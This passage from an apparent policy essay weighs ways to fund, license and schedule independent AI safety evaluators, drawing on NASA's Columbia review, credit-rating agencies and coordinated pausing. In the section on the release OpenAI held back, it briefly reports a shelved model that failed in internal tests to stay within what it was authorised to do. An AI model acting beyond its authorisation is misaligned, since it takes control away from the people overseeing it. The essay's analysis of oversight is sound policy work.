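A common fund would handle payment better than the current arrangements, because an evaluator chosen by the fund would have less reason to please the company it reviews. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role at OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But a fund couldn't quickly increase the number of evaluators, since METR already had money and struggled to hire. It also couldn't require companies to give access or delay a release unless they had accepted those terms when they joined.

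A different proposal would create a market for private auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants governments to set safety standards and license organisations to check AI companies against them. Companies that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. An auditor whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

The policy analyst Scholl objects in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors would compete to meet the minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible. He points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which banks paid to rate bundles of loans. A bank that didn't like a rating could go to another agency. The agencies had licences too, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

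Before the Grenfell fire, developers in England could often shop around in much the same way. Scholl's objection probably matters less while auditors are scarce, because an auditor with a long queue can easily replace a lost client. The pressure would grow as more auditors entered the market and the shortage eased.

Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping around for an auditor, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is meant to improve auditors' methods. A government could keep some competition by sending more cases to auditors whose past conclusions had held up. That would require years of results, and serious AI accidents might be too rare for the government to tell good auditors from lucky ones.

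The table applies the four questions to each proposal. The first row describes what the Columbia board recommended, before NASA changed it.

| Proposal | Who sets the date? | What starts the review? | Who pays? | If it is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical authority | Shuttle managers | A waiver request, an anomaly or a coming launch | NASA headquarters | No waiver, so no launch |
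| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic sets release dates | METR's access is continuous | Donors; AI companies provide free use of models | Release can go ahead |
| Fixed review dates | The calendar | The calendar | Depends on the scheme | Release can go ahead |
| Review during training | The company | A new training run or saved version | Depends on the scheme | Training continues unless the company stops it |
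| Common fund | The company, unless members agree otherwise | Depends on the members' agreement | The fund | Release can go ahead, unless members agree otherwise |
| Licensed auditors | The company | The company asks for certification | The company | No certificate or legal protection, but release is still possible |

Only the Columbia board's proposal would have stopped a launch because a review was unfinished. The AI proposals mostly change who reviews the evidence, when reviewers see it and who pays them. These changes may produce better findings but don't guarantee that a company will wait for them.

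### The release OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In the company's internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned date when its own tests went badly is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override bad test results at a leading AI company. But OpenAI set the date, ran the tests, paid the testers and decided what the results meant, so the case doesn't show how it would treat an outside evaluator who reported bad results or needed more time.

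OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual by waiting. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so its customers already had a new model. The company was under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and another incident could have been very damaging. Customers also have reasons to avoid a model that goes beyond its instructions. But a company may be slower to act on a fault that mostly threatens people who never use the product.

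Outsiders also don't know how often OpenAI saw worrying results and released a model anyway. They can't infer much about that rate from one shelved model. A more useful record would list every test a model failed before release, who wanted to wait, and who decided to go ahead. NASA's decision in 2006 is easier to judge because the public knows two senior officials opposed the launch.

### The case for keeping reviewers under time pressure

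A reviewer who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline may keep asking questions long after the answers have stopped mattering. In the earlier cost model, officials who barely felt the cost of delay chose a review more than twice as long as the best one. The Columbia board called deadlines an important management tool. It wanted NASA to have a realistic schedule, with safety judged by people who weren't responsible for meeting it.

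One compromise is to give evaluators a fixed period that starts only when they have everything they need. If the period were 20 business days, a company that handed over the right version of its model five days late would delay its own release by five days. Evaluators who wanted longer would have to publish what remained unfinished and why it mattered. A senior person could still end the review, as Griffin did, but would have to take responsibility for overruling the evaluators.

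Waiting is also harder to justify if competitors don't wait. A company that holds a model back for a month loses sales, and the public may be no safer if a rival releases something equally dangerous. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race in which, under some conditions, the trailing player speeds up when the leader pauses. Amodei similarly rejects a complete halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

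Companies could agree to wait together. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor would test several companies' models, and all the companies would pause if any model failed. A company that paused would then lose less to its rivals. However, the auditor would be a bottleneck for all of them, and competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

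The companies would also need to know that their rivals were keeping the agreement. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could check from inside, which may be their most useful role. They could confirm a pause without revealing the company's technical secrets to its competitors.

A law could require every company to wait for an outside review. Amodei had earlier called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes testing, audits and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that tests and audits will have much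 force unless the law specifies what happens after a bad result. The law would also have to specify what happens if a review is unfinished.

A legal requirement would put companies in the same country on equal terms, though it wouldn't bind rivals elsewhere. It would also send them all to the same few evaluators. METR's six people at Anthropic equal about a sixth of the 35 employees it had in the summer. Similar teams at five companies would take 30, leaving five to develop new tests and do everything else.
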